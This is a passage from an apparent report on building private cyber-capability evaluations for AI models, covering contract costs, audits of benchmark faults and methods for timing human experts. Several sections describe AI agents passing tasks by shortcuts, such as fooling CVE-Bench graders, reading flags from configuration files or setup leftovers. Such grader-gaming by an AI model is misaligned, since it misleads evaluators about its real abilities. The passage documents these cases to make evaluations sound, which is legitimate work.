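The £8,100 pays for the 54 fixed hours. Each hour of solving time adds £150 for the reviewer and £100 for each expert, or £450 with three experts. The table applies these costs to several suites of 20.

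| Suite | One challenge | 20 challenges |
|---|---:|---:|
| Six-hour challenges, three experts | £10,800 | £216,000 |
| Six-hour challenges, nobody timed | £9,000 | £180,000 |
| Six-hour challenges, ten experts | £15,000 | £300,000 |
| 90-minute challenges, three experts | £8,775 | £175,500 |
| 24-hour challenges, three experts | £18,900 | £378,000 |
| 24-hour challenges, ten experts | £35,700 | £714,000 |
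| Six-hour challenges, three experts, one in four discarded before timing | £13,800 | £276,000 |

Making the challenges easier saves little money, because each one still needs a target built. Harder challenges are expensive mainly because of the time experts spend being timed on them. Timing three experts accounts for 17% of the cost of a six-hour challenge and 38% of the cost of a 24-hour one. With ten experts, timing takes up two-thirds of the budget for the 24-hour suite. The figures for the hard suites are probably too low, since the formula includes no extra time for designing, building or fixing harder challenges.

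Experts who fail also have to be paid. If the evaluator wants three completed attempts at each six-hour challenge and half of all attempts succeed, it needs about six experts per challenge. If the unsuccessful experts also work for six hours, the timing would cost £3,600 per challenge and £252,000 for the whole suite.

This formula does not fit a range, but the same hourly rate allows a rough check on the two range contracts. Preparing two attack paths for the Singapore defence exercise took up to 4,800 hours, which would cost £720,000 at £150 an hour, an amount between the Hack The Box and SpecterOps awards. The SpecterOps award would pay for about 6,660 hours at that rate, although SpecterOps may well have charged more per hour, or charged for material it already had.

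### How long delivery takes

An evaluator that buys through government procurement waits months before anyone starts building. The Gray Swan, Rethink Priorities, Hack The Box and SpecterOps contracts started 7 to 15 weeks after the bid deadline. DSIT chose SpecterOps within three weeks of the deadline, over Christmas, but the contract did not start for another two months.

SpecterOps had less than four months from the award to the end of its contract, Hack The Box had six and a half, and Rethink Priorities had nearly ten. The Gray Swan contract ran for four months. The award date in its notice must be wrong, because it is two months after the work began and 20 days after DSIT published the notice.

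At least two of the contracts ended later than DSIT first planned. The order form for Rethink Priorities set an initial period of four months, with two more to follow, ending on 3 June 2025. The notice that DSIT published that October gives an end date of 30 September. The order form for Hack The Box allowed just under three months, to 31 March 2025, but the notice gives 30 June, which about doubles the contract's length. DSIT does not explain either change, but the suppliers may have needed more time, or AISI may have asked for more work. An earlier contract with Rethink Priorities, for evaluation tasks not specifically about cyber, grew in price as well as length. DSIT (2024) raised the price by half, from £155,012 to £232,518, within three months of the contract's start.

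Government budgets can also interrupt the work. DSIT took longer than expected to arrange the Rethink Priorities contract, so part of it fell into the next financial year, for which DSIT had not yet confirmed funding. DSIT therefore added a clause that let either side end the contract on 31 March 2025 with a month's notice. A supplier whose contract might end early has a reason to finish challenges one at a time instead of building 20 in parallel.

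AISI may have had its first range well before the contract ended in June 2025. Hack The Box could send an invoice after the preparatory phase and again after each scenario, and DSIT agreed to approve payment as Hack The Box successfully completed each one.

Buying tasks individually looks faster. Under the bounty, authors had until 14 December 2024 to submit a design, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) promised feedback by 19 January. Finished work was due by 15 March, three months after the design deadline, although AISI hoped to have most of it a month earlier. These were planned dates, and AISI had already postponed the design deadline by two weeks because of high interest.

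### Why the contracts don't give a price per challenge

DSIT has not published the number of challenges delivered under any of the six contracts, so the price per challenge can't be calculated. Its order forms refer to separate schedules for the specification and the prices, but the public versions leave both out. Rethink Priorities' schedules are missing even though it told DSIT that nothing in its contract was commercially sensitive. In an order form for one of Trail of Bits' contracts, DSIT has blacked out the subject, the dates and the charges, and the form lists the supplier's fee as commercially sensitive.

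DSIT's order forms give "Estimated Year 1 Charges", a figure that is easy to mistake for a price. DSIT uses it to calculate how much each side could owe the other if something went wrong. The figure is £817,500 for Rethink Priorities, exactly one and a half times the value in the award notice, and £754,166 for Hack The Box, about 28% above the award.

AISI's suite had 96 challenges in July 2026. If all of them had come from the £545,000 contract with Rethink Priorities, each would have cost about £5,700. Some almost certainly came from elsewhere, so DSIT must have paid more than that per contract challenge still in the suite. There is no similar way to find an upper limit. If Rethink Priorities delivered 20 challenges, they cost £27,250 each. At the illustrative budget's £10,800 per challenge, the contract would have bought 50, but that only restates the budget's assumptions.

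For ranges, the limit is a maximum rather than a minimum. Hack The Box was to invoice for "each Scenario", which implies at least two, so the average price per scenario was no more than £295,250, including the preparatory phase. A scenario might be a whole network or a different attack on the same one, so it is unclear whether this is the price of a range.

The price per challenge also depends on whether rejected challenges are counted. If a supplier delivers 30 challenges and the buyer rejects ten because they are broken, too easy or too similar to others, the contract costs 50% more per usable challenge than per delivered one. DSIT has not published how much work it rejected, and AISI may have discovered some faults only after the contracts had ended.

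Computing is another cost that either the buyer or the supplier may pay. Under the Faculty order form, the supplier pays for computing up to a redacted limit and DSIT pays the rest. This split may not matter much for an ordinary suite, since AISI's runs cost only about $10 each. Developing a range on many virtual machines over several months could cost much more.

The contract values exclude the cost of the buyer's own staff. AISI staff had to write the requirements, compare the bids, attend the weekly meetings that DSIT required of Rethink Priorities, and test the delivered work. If an employee spends two working days on each challenge, a suite of 20 takes 40 working days, or about two months of one person's time.

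## How is a challenge checked before its results are trusted?

A new challenge can have four kinds of fault. It may be unsolvable, it may have an unintended solution, its grader may give the wrong verdict, or its instructions may leave out something the solver needs. The table shows how each fault biases an estimate of a model's ability.

| Fault | Typical cause | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
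| Unsolvable challenge | A missing file, or a server that does not start | Too low |
| Unintended solution | A password left in a readable file | Too high |
| Grader accepts failures | A check for signs of an attack, not for its result | Too high |
| Grader rejects successes | A list of accepted outcomes that omits a valid one | Too low |
| Missing instruction | A rule or file format that only the author knows | Usually too low |

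Suppose a model would solve 12 of 20 challenges, or 60%, if they all worked properly. If two of those 12 are unsolvable, the score falls to 50%. If two of the other eight have easy shortcuts, it rises to 70%. If the suite has both faults, the score is 60% again, but only because the errors happen to cancel, and even a perfect model could not get above 90%. An evaluator who saw a 90% score might think the suite could still measure stronger models when it was already saturated.

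Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, sort such faults by which of two conditions they violate. A task is valid if a model can complete it exactly when it has the skill under test. An outcome is valid if the grader reports success exactly when the model has succeeded. They turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their grading, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

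### The solver and the second expert

The easiest check is to build the challenge from scratch on a clean machine and run the reference solver against it. Testing the author's own copy is less reliable, because that copy may depend on a file or setting the author forgot to include. When Zhang and colleagues added a challenge to Cybench, an automated test ran its solution script and compared the result with the flag. Another test confirmed that each server was running. In the version of Cybench for Inspect, AISI's testing software, a single command repeats the solver test.

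A clean build would expose most of the faults that Lee and colleagues found in NYU CTF Bench. Of the 26 challenges they flagged, nine lacked files needed to build the target, seven relied on network addresses that outsiders could not reach, and five lacked other essential files. The other five only looked broken because of oddities, such as fake flags, that their creators had apparently planted on purpose. The 21 faulty challenges make up 10% of the collection, and Lee and colleagues list only ten of them as rebuilt.

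A challenge can pass this test even if a model cannot solve it. *Cyber-Zero* left out nine tasks from InterCode-CTF, another public collection. Two involved images, which a text-only model cannot read, though a script containing the answer could still pass the test. The other seven needed competition servers. Several of these had shut down, so a solver would have failed on the tasks that needed them. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) excluded ten tasks from the same collection.

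A reference solver shows that someone who already knows the solution can complete the challenge, but not that the instructions lead to that solution or that no easier one exists. Every challenge also needs to be checked. AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, which covers tests of how well models act on their own, asks developers to show that a person or a frontier model can complete at least one sample of an evaluation. In a suite of 20 challenges, meeting only that minimum would leave 19 untested.

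The next check is to give the challenge to a second expert who has not seen the solution. METR's *Quality Assurance*, a guide for task authors, recommends this as the best way to find faults, provided the person has the same resources as the AI agent. This check is especially good at revealing missing instructions. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, argue that experts are the least likely to spell out their assumptions, because they take so much for granted. In one of their examples, the model is told to inspect a project's history with Git, a program that records changes to code, but Git is not installed on the machine.

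If the second expert fails, the evaluator has to find out why. It can show the expert the solution and ask whether someone could reasonably have reached it from the instructions and files. If not, the challenge is faulty, and the time the expert spent on it is not a valid measure of its difficulty.

An expert who solves the challenge may still miss an unintended solution, because experts usually stop after finding one route. Suppose one expert in five would notice a particular shortcut. One expert would miss it 80% of the time, three would all miss it 51% of the time, and ten would all miss it 11% of the time.

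An evaluator can get more from a few testers by giving them different information. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this approach for tasks used to train a model. Some testers saw the grading rules and looked for ways to earn credit without achieving the goal. Others saw only what the solver would see and looked for ambiguities, missing information and shortcuts. Disagreement between the two groups helped identify faulty tasks.

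### Trying to fool the grader

The reference solver shows that the grader accepts one correct attempt. To find false successes, someone has to submit attempts that should fail, such as an empty answer, a guessed flag, an attack that stops halfway or no action at all. In the airline section of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. Those tasks asked for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader checked only that the records had stayed the same.

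CVE-Bench's creators had a working attack for each of its 40 vulnerabilities, but when they applied the checklist, they found serious grading faults that those attacks had not revealed. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) describes two main repairs.

One corrected grader checked for attacks that extract information from a database by making it pause and measuring the delay. The original grader searched the database's log for the command that causes a pause, so an agent could pass by placing the command in a part of the query that the database never executed. The new grader requires the agent to retrieve data from a specific column. This change affected nine tasks and reduced agents' success rates by up to 32.5%.

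The other problem involved attacks that trick a web application into contacting a forbidden server. The original grader checked whether anything had contacted the server, so an agent could pass by contacting it directly. In the new version, the server accepts traffic only from the web application. This affected three tasks, and success rates fell by up to 10%.

Both figures are too large to be percentage-point falls in the score for the whole suite. Nine of the 40 tasks are worth 22.5 points and three are worth 7.5, so repairing them could not have lowered the total score by more than those amounts. The checklist paper calls the larger fall absolute, which suggests that the percentages refer to a smaller group of tasks. They show that the faults mattered a lot where they occurred, but subtracting 32.5 points from an old CVE-Bench score would overcorrect it.

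Zhu and colleagues also corrected two tasks that had counted a failed login as a success, and one that let an attacker open the administrator's page without a password. Several tasks used the same version of one application, and each copy contained all of that version's flaws, so the researchers restricted each copy to stop one attack from solving all of these tasks.

A grader can also be too strict. The original CVE-Bench paper acknowledges that its grader could miss a real attack whose outcome is not among the eight it accepts. The evaluator therefore needs to test the grader with unusual correct solutions as well as wrong ones.

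Comparing a vulnerable program with a repaired one, as BountyBench does, is stricter than looking for signs of an attack, but it can still credit a model for triggering the wrong flaw. CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks, gives a model a description of a known flaw and asks for an input that triggers it. The input passes if it crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) examined one complete run of the benchmark by the model GLM-5.3, which passed 1,286 tasks. They judged that 89 of the passing inputs had triggered a different flaw that the repaired version also fixed, and they had too little evidence to decide on another ten. Excluding these 99 lowered the pass rate from 85.3% to 78.8%.

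The same grader also wrongly rejected some inputs. Ding and Wu judged that 20 of the 149 inputs that crashed both versions had triggered the right flaw. Some of these may have crashed the repaired version because the repair was incomplete. In this run, the grader's errors helped the model much more often than they hurt it. Many of the judgements came from another AI model, and Ding and Wu had not yet validated them independently, so the exact counts may change.

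*CyberDualEval* (2026) uses a narrower comparison to avoid giving credit for exploiting the wrong flaw, which its test models occasionally did after failing to exploit the intended one. In all but two of its 154 test phases, it also generates a new random flag when the challenge starts. Random flags don't prevent shortcuts, so most of the work of checking a simple flag challenge is checking the routes to the flag. In designing its challenges, Irregular tries to remove alternative routes, such as stealing someone's password when the challenge is meant to test finding a vulnerability.

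### Repeated builds and early model runs

A challenge that works once may fail the next time. In the original CVE-Bench, the website and the grader started at the same time, and the result could depend on which was ready first. Zhu and colleagues fixed this, allowed more time for slow operations, and recorded exact software package versions so that later builds would match.

Unstable challenges usually make a model look weaker than it is. If a target fails to start properly in 10% of runs, a model that would otherwise succeed 80% of the time will succeed only 72% of the time. A few test builds may not reveal the problem, since five builds would all work 59% of the time. An evaluator would need 22 builds to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure, which is quick for a single web application but could take days for a large cyber range.

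Building a challenge repeatedly on one day cannot show what will break later. One section of OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary computer programs, uses live websites. According to Zhu and colleagues, changes to those sites broke 13 of the section's 46 tasks and lowered one agent's score there by 28 percentage points. A private challenge can avoid this problem by using frozen copies of everything it needs. Rerunning the solver before testing each new model would catch most of the remaining failures.

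The last check is to run some models and read the transcripts of everything they did. The checklist recommends looking first at surprising results. If an agent fails easy tasks, those tasks may be broken, and if it succeeds only on hard ones, it may have found a shortcut. Zhu and colleagues found the fault with the forbidden server this way, after an agent based on GPT-4o, a relatively weak model, kept passing a complex task that should have required it to build a malicious website.

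*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a 0% success rate over many runs as a sign of a broken task or grader before concluding that the model lacks the ability. An accidental misconfiguration made one of AISI's cyber evaluations impossible to solve, according to the institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026). This check works well for easy challenges, but even a strong model may fail the hardest ones every time for legitimate reasons, so the reference solver and the second expert provide better evidence for those.

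Transcripts of runs can reveal faults that are hard to see in the task files. Zhang and colleagues inspected their Cybench runs by hand and found that one agent had recovered a flag from temporary data left over from the setup. Wang and colleagues built an AI auditor to find faults in benchmarks, and it found more when it could read records of runs as well as the task files. On Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the auditor found 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers had independently decided to fix.

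However, a transcript can only reveal shortcuts that the model took or nearly took, and a stronger model may find one that earlier models missed. When Zhu and colleagues assessed Cybench in 2025, it passed every task and grading check, and they recorded no vulnerabilities in its implementation. But CAISI later searched its own logs and found agents reading a flag from a configuration file. Evaluators therefore have to keep reading transcripts after a challenge enters the suite. AISI does this by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes.

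The choice of transcripts can also bias the score. If reviewers read only the successes, they will remove shortcuts but leave unsolvable challenges, and the corrected score will be too low. Reading only the failures makes it too high. When time is short, reading a random sample of both is safer than searching for results that look wrong.

### How many faults get through

Audits of public benchmarks give some idea of how often these checks fail, although each audit counts something different. CVE-Bench had reproduced every attack in its suite, but its two main repairs still affected between nine and 12 of its 40 tasks (22.5% to 30%), depending on how many tasks needed both.

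Ding and Wu found inconsistent materials in 338 CyberGym tasks (22.4%). In 205 of them, the supposedly repaired program still contained a flaw that fitted the description. In another 110, the description and the recorded repair both pointed to a different flaw from the one in the reference crash. Many of the 338 tasks remained usable, and GLM-5.3 passed 234 of them. CyberGym's tasks come from records of past software bugs, where the description, repair and crash report can easily be mismatched. Someone who writes every part of a custom challenge is less likely to introduce such mismatches.

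In the broadest count, Wang and colleagues' auditor flagged major problems in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, including 14.1% of coding tasks and 20.6% of tasks that require agents to use tools. Some of these are false alarms. Experts who checked the auditor's additional findings on seven Terminal-Bench 2 tasks fully agreed with about 73% of those findings. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering benchmark. This suggests that the faults on those benchmarks mostly made scores understate ability, but the flagged tasks may also have been harder than the rest.

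Hiring experts does not prevent these problems. More than 1,000 specialists contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions. Researchers at FutureHouse, a scientific research organisation, later concluded that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong (Gabor, *Every Benchmark is Broken*). The exam's written questions did not require anyone to build a target, so the errors came from the content rather than from faulty software.

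No evaluator appears to have published a fault rate for a private cyber suite. The 10% rate found in NYU CTF Bench may be too high for a private suite, since many of those faults arose when outsiders tried to rebuild old competition puzzles without all the files. A buyer that insists on a clean build should catch nearly all such faults before paying. The faults in CVE-Bench are more worrying because they remained despite working solvers and a first public release. A custom suite that grades the effects of attacks could easily have similar faults, while a grader that checks simple flags has fewer ways to go wrong.

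### Checking a challenge in secret

Secrecy makes several of these checks harder. AISI's range contract, recorded on Contracts Finder, bans the use of logged models, so a supplier cannot try the challenge on an ordinary commercial model and read the transcript, or ask one to audit the files as Wang and colleagues did. The supplier can still use open-weight models, but these may miss a shortcut that the strongest models would find. AISI may have to do this part of the checking itself, possibly after the supplier's contract has ended.

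A private challenge also has fewer reviewers, and NYU CTF Bench shows that a single review can look complete and still miss faults. *Cyber-Zero* lists seven NYU CTF Bench challenges with network problems, mostly caused by missing configuration files. Only four of them are among the 21 that Lee and colleagues found faulty. If Lee and colleagues caught the same share of all the faulty challenges in the collection, there would be about 37 instead of 21. This is only a rough guess, because seven is a very small sample and the two teams may have used different standards.

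An evaluator can get more scrutiny for a challenge without making it public by having it reviewed in stages. One expert first attempts the challenge without the solution, a different expert with full access to the grader then attacks it, and the evaluator's own staff read the first model runs. Everyone can work on the evaluator's machines under a confidentiality agreement. This adds independent reviewers where they are most useful, but each of them is another person who could leak the challenge, and a handful of specialists still cannot replace hundreds of competing teams.

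The evaluator can also publish challenges once it retires them, along with their solvers, graders and a record of past results. Outsiders could then look for faults. If the same people built and checked the challenges that remain private, outsiders could also estimate how common faults are in those. This review would come late, perhaps after a government or an AI company has acted on the results, but it could still lead to a correction.

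If an evaluator retires challenges once models solve them reliably, the retired group will contain too many with easy shortcuts and almost none that are unsolvable, which would give outsiders a misleading picture of the rest of the suite. Retiring a few challenges at random would give a fairer sample, but the evaluator would lose some that still work. An evaluator that cannot spare any could at least publish how many challenges it has repaired or discarded, and for which kinds of fault, without revealing their contents.

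## How is difficulty measured by timing experts?

The second expert, who checks a private challenge for faults, also provides its first solve time. That time alone is a weak guide to difficulty, because another equally qualified expert might take a third as long or three times as long. To produce a human baseline, an evaluator has to hire several people, test them under the same conditions, and decide in advance how to handle failed attempts.

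### From hiring to the final figure

The evaluator starts by recruiting people whose specialty matches the challenge. Web hacking, cryptography and attacks on compiled programs require different knowledge, so an expert in one may be slow at another. Lyptus Research offered its recruits tasks matched to their skills. METR did much the same for HCAST, its collection of software tasks for testing AI. METR's contractors had worked professionally in the relevant field for about five years on average. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 97 HCAST tasks. These cover cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning, so only part of the timing data concerns hacking.

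Each expert then gets the same instructions, files and tools as the model. METR had its contractors work inside the platform it uses to run AI agents. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents look for real vulnerabilities in a university network of about 8,000 machines. The professionals and agents all used the same kind of virtual machine, running a version of Linux made for security testing.

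The professionals and the researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, had identical machines but ran into different obstacles. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows computer through a graphical web page that ARTEMIS struggled to operate. But ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers refused to load its page. In a timed challenge, an obstacle like that could add an hour unrelated to the skill being tested, so someone should check that the expert's machine works with the target before timing starts.

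The evaluator also needs a time limit for each challenge. METR paid its contractors for up to eight hours per task. A single limit for a whole suite is cheaper to organise but produces much less information. For example, in 2024 XBOW, a company that sells automated hacking software, gave five professional penetration testers 40 hours to solve as many as they could of 104 new web challenges. Outside security firms had written the challenges for the purpose. According to *XBOW validation benchmarks* (Waisman, 2024), the firms received a list of vulnerability types to cover and designed the rest themselves.

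The most senior tester solved 85% of the challenges, the next most senior solved 59%, and all five together solved 87.5%. These results allowed a useful comparison with XBOW's own system, which also solved 85%, but they did not measure how long each challenge takes. Forty hours for 104 challenges is only 23 minutes each. The testers left 13 challenges unsolved, and the published results do not show which of these they tried for hours and which they never had time to open. The test is now mainly of historical interest because XBOW made all 104 challenges public in November 2024, and RedPick's *XBOW CTF Lab*, a page from the makers of a security tool, reports a perfect score on them in March 2026.

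Pay affects how long experts take as well as the budget. METR gave bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other contractors. Without a reward for speed, an expert on an hourly rate has no reason to hurry. But Kwa and colleagues found that METR's scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early, because they could earn more by moving on to a task that suited them better. Lin and colleagues avoided this by paying everyone a flat $2,000, but that gave nobody a financial reason to be quick. A reasonable compromise is to pay for every hour up to the limit, so that experts lose no money by persisting, and add a bonus for success that shrinks slowly with time.

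During the session, the evaluator has to record when the expert was working. Lin and colleagues saved a video of the screen every minute, logged commands and network connections, and asked participants to note when they started and stopped and why they were pursuing a target. They counted people as active if they had typed something within a three-minute window. Active time did not correlate with success, partly because some participants started a long scan and came back later for the results. For a timed challenge, it makes sense to include time spent waiting for a program in the solve time and exclude meals and sleep. The evaluator should keep both elapsed and active time in case someone later prefers a different rule.

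The log also has to record when work actually began. One participant in Lin and colleagues' study researched the university's public systems extensively before receiving the virtual machine, then made faster progress than the official clock would suggest and finished with the highest score. With a private challenge, the evaluator can prevent such early research by withholding even the description until the session starts.

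METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, so times for very short challenges are a poor measure of hacking skill. Contractors also spent over a quarter of their time looking up things they had once known, such as how to forward network traffic from one port to another.

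### Averaging on a logarithmic scale

Solve times are usually lopsided because a few people take far longer than the rest, while nobody can take less than zero. Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, surveyed 29 people who had tried challenges from a national competition in Austria. Two beginners reported their times for a puzzle called Nokia. The mean was 5.12 hours and the standard deviation was 6.89 hours, so one must have taken about 15 minutes and the other about 10 hours.

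The mean of 5.12 hours is almost entirely the slower person's time. An evaluator can reduce this effect by averaging the logarithms of the times and converting the result back to hours, which gives the geometric mean:

exp[(ln *t*₁ + ln *t*₂ + … + ln *t*ₙ) / *n*]

The geometric mean for the two beginners is 1.6 hours. It gives equal weight to taking twice as long as usual and taking half as long. METR uses it because its contractors' times were roughly lognormal (their logarithms followed a bell curve) and because it predicted AI models' success better than the ordinary mean did.

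The calculations below assume that a challenge's solve times are lognormal, with a median of 4 hours and a standard deviation of 0.8 in the natural log of the time. About two-thirds of solvers would then take between 1.8 and 8.9 hours. This spread seems realistic given Schachner and Wachter's data on five challenges. The log standard deviation of a lognormal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s* is the square root of ln(1 + *s*²/*m*²), which ranges from about 0.5 to 1.0 across their challenges. Their samples were tiny and the times were self-reported. The samples also mixed beginners with experts, so specialists alone might vary less.

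### Experts who fail

Even carefully chosen professionals often fail. On the HCAST tasks, METR's contractors succeeded in 286 of about 460 attempts. METR calculated each task's length from the successes alone. It reasoned that many failures had causes that would not affect an AI model, such as boredom, interruption or lack of the right expertise. It also argued that measuring how the chance of success grows with time would require far more attempts on every task.

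However, Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long tasks, where often fewer than half of attempts succeeded. People who finish before a deadline are disproportionately the fast ones. The table shows the size of the error for an eight-hour limit and a log standard deviation of 0.8.

| True median time | Experts who finish within 8 hours | Geometric mean of those who finish |
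|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 hours | 96% | 1.9 hours |
| 4 hours | 81% | 3.0 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.2 hours |
| 16 hours | 19% | 5.1 hours |
| 32 hours | 4% | 5.8 hours |

The error is small for a two-hour challenge, but a 32-hour challenge looks less than twice as long as a 4-hour one. Collecting more times under the same limit would not correct this. A model that solves the 32-hour challenge would get credit for a task of under six hours, so its estimated time horizon would be too low.

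A better method treats a failure at the limit as a time of "longer than eight hours". Statisticians call this a censored observation, and have for decades handled medical trials that end while some patients are still alive in the same way. The evaluator chooses the median that makes all the results most likely. Each success contributes the probability density at its recorded time, and each failure contributes the probability of taking longer than the limit.

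Suppose four experts try a challenge. Three finish, in 2, 4 and 6 hours, and the fourth is still working after 8. The geometric mean of the three successful times is 3.6 hours. Counting the fourth attempt as an 8-hour finish raises the estimate to 4.4 hours. Treating it as censored, with the log standard deviation fixed at 0.8, gives about 5.0 hours. When more than half the experts finish, the evaluator can also use the median of all the attempts, because the unfinished ones belong at the slow end whatever their eventual times. Here the median is 5 hours, halfway between 4 and 6.

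The rule is harder to apply to people who give up early. Someone who stops after three hours has taken "longer than three hours", but people tend to stop because they are stuck, so they would probably have needed more time than someone who was still making progress at that point. The ordinary calculation doesn't account for this, so it makes the challenge look too easy. Recording the time when someone gave up as a solve time is worse. Schachner and Wachter report an average "time to solution" of 3.25 hours for a cryptography challenge called KDF_Dream, but that average can only be reached by including all four people who tried, although at most two solved it.

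An attempt should not count if the target crashed. If the expert turns out to lack the right specialty, the evaluator may exclude the attempt, but only under a rule written before the session. Without that rule, the evaluator might be tempted to exclude everyone who failed. It also helps to publish the success rate beside the estimated time, because a lognormal curve assumes that everyone would eventually solve the challenge, and some people might never do so.

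If no expert solves the challenge within the time limit, the evaluator learns only that the median solve time is probably longer than the limit. Even if the median equaled the limit, three experts would all run out of time in one case out of eight. Failure by everyone in a larger group is stronger evidence that the median exceeds the limit, but it doesn't show by how much.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial that AISI commissioned from RAND. The trial gave 157 participants three attack chains, each made up of challenges that together form a complete attack. Half of the participants could use AI chatbots. According to RAND's follow-up study, the participants were novices and people with technical backgrounds, not expert hackers, and had eight hours. Nearly all of them failed the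 two harder chains, with or without AI.

The trial was designed to measure how much AI helps people, and failures are valid results for that purpose. As a measure of difficulty, it mainly provides a lower limit for non-experts on two of the three chains. Even with ten times as many participants of the same kind, it could not have shown how many hours an expert would need for either chain.

### The fastest of many

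It is tempting to use the first-solve times from public competitions as if they were expert times. But even if all the solvers were equally skilled, the gap between the fastest attempt and a typical one would grow with their number. If each of *N* independent solvers has probability *F*(*t*) of finishing by time *t*, the chance that at least one of them has finished is:

1 − [1 − *F*(*t*)]ᴺ

Setting this to one-half gives the typical fastest time. For the challenge with a median of 4 hours, the results are as follows.

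| Independent solvers | Typical fastest time |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4 hours |
| 10 | 72 minutes |
| 100 | 33 minutes |
| 1,000 | 19 minutes |
| 10,000 | 11 minutes |

The challenge is equally hard in every row. Real competitions cover most of this range. Anthropic entered its models in several of them and reports 161 teams in one and 10,460 in another. Two challenges with the same first-solve time are therefore not equally difficult if one comes from a small event and the other from a large one.

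An evaluator could estimate the median solve time from the first-solve time, but the estimate depends heavily on the spread. If solve times are lognormal and the first of 1,000 solvers finishes in 19 minutes, the median would be about an hour and a half with a log standard deviation of 0.5, but nearly eight hours with one of 1.0. The fastest time alone is not enough to determine the spread. The calculation also relies on the extreme end of the distribution, where the lognormal assumption is least reliable.

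The number of solvers is also uncertain, though this matters less. NeuroGrid, a 72-hour event that Hack The Box ran in November 2025, had 1,337 registered teams without AI agents. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 958 of them attempted at least one of the 36 challenges and roughly 46% finished one, which would be about 440 teams. In the example above, the typical fastest time would be 17 minutes among 1,337 solvers and 23 minutes among 440.

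First-solve times are also hard to interpret when people compete in teams. If four members work on a challenge together, a first-solve time of one hour could represent four hours of labour. Members may instead divide the challenges between them, and then the time includes one person's work plus any wait before that person started the challenge. Competition records usually include the submission time but not the names of everyone who helped.

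Late starts, by contrast, inflate the times. The clock normally starts when the event opens or the challenge appears, but a team may spend its first ten hours on something else. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports a median solve time of 1,564 minutes, or just over 26 hours, at the company's 2024 event, counted from the start of the event. Teams presumably spent much of that time sleeping or solving other challenges. Late starts affect first-solve times less than medians, because in a large event someone usually starts each challenge immediately. But only a few teams have a realistic chance of solving the hardest challenges, and all of them may have started with easier ones.

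Teamwork and late starts could cancel each other out, but there is no reason to expect them to on any particular challenge. First-solve times can still roughly rank challenges from the same event by difficulty, but they do not measure the hours of work a challenge takes. If 1,000 solvers had met the assumptions above, the 11-minute first-solve time that marked the limit of the 2024 models on Cybench would correspond to a median solve time of about 2 hours and 20 minutes.

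### How little three experts settle

Timing people under proper conditions removes these distortions, but it leaves a lot of random error when only a few people take part. Suppose three experts all finish, with a geometric mean time of 4 hours. If the standard deviation of the log times is known to be 0.8, the standard error of their mean is 0.8/√3, or about 0.46. The 95% interval for the geometric mean is then 4 × exp(±1.96 × 0.46), or about 1.6 to 9.9 hours.

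| Experts who finish | 95% interval around an estimate of 4 hours |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.8 to 19.2 hours |
| 3 | 1.6 to 9.9 hours |
| 5 | 2.0 to 8.1 hours |
| 10 | 2.4 to 6.6 hours |
| 30 | 3.0 to 5.3 hours |

Timing three experts is enough to distinguish a four-hour challenge from one that takes 20 minutes or three days, but not from one that takes two or eight hours. To know the typical time to within 25%, an evaluator would need to time about 50 experts per challenge. This is infeasible for a private suite because of the cost and because 50 people would then know the solution.

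Even these intervals are optimistic, because the evaluator doesn't know the spread in advance. If the evaluator estimated it from the same three times and got 0.8, the interval would run from about half an hour to 29 hours. It is therefore sensible to estimate one spread from all the timed challenges in a suite and apply it to each, which works if no challenge's times are much more variable than the others'.

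METR's data are similarly thin. It had no suitable successful attempts for 21 of the 97 HCAST tasks and used its researchers' estimates instead. The 286 successes were spread over the other 76 tasks, an average of just under four each. Even so, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, across HCAST and two other collections.

Timing more experts would narrow the interval but would not remove an error that affects all of them. If the deadline makes all the successful times too short, averaging 30 of them gives a precise estimate that is still too low. For a long challenge, an evaluator who can pay for 48 expert hours may do better to hire two people for up to 24 hours each than six people for up to eight hours each.

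### Who counts as an expert

How long a challenge takes depends on which group of people attempts it. In Schachner and Wachter's survey, the average time for CorpoFeed, a beginner-level challenge about exploiting a compiled program, fell steadily with experience.

| Self-described level | People who tried CorpoFeed | Solved it | Average time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Beginner | 4 | 50% | 3.0 hours |
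| Intermediate | 8 | 100% | 1.7 hours |
| Advanced | 3 | 100% | 1.0 hour |
| Expert | 3 | 100% | 0.6 hours |

The beginners took nearly five times as long as the experts, and half of them failed. The groups were too small for the exact ratio to be reliable, and participants labeled their own skill levels. But with a difference this large, an evaluator who recruited carelessly could measure a one-hour challenge as a five-hour one.

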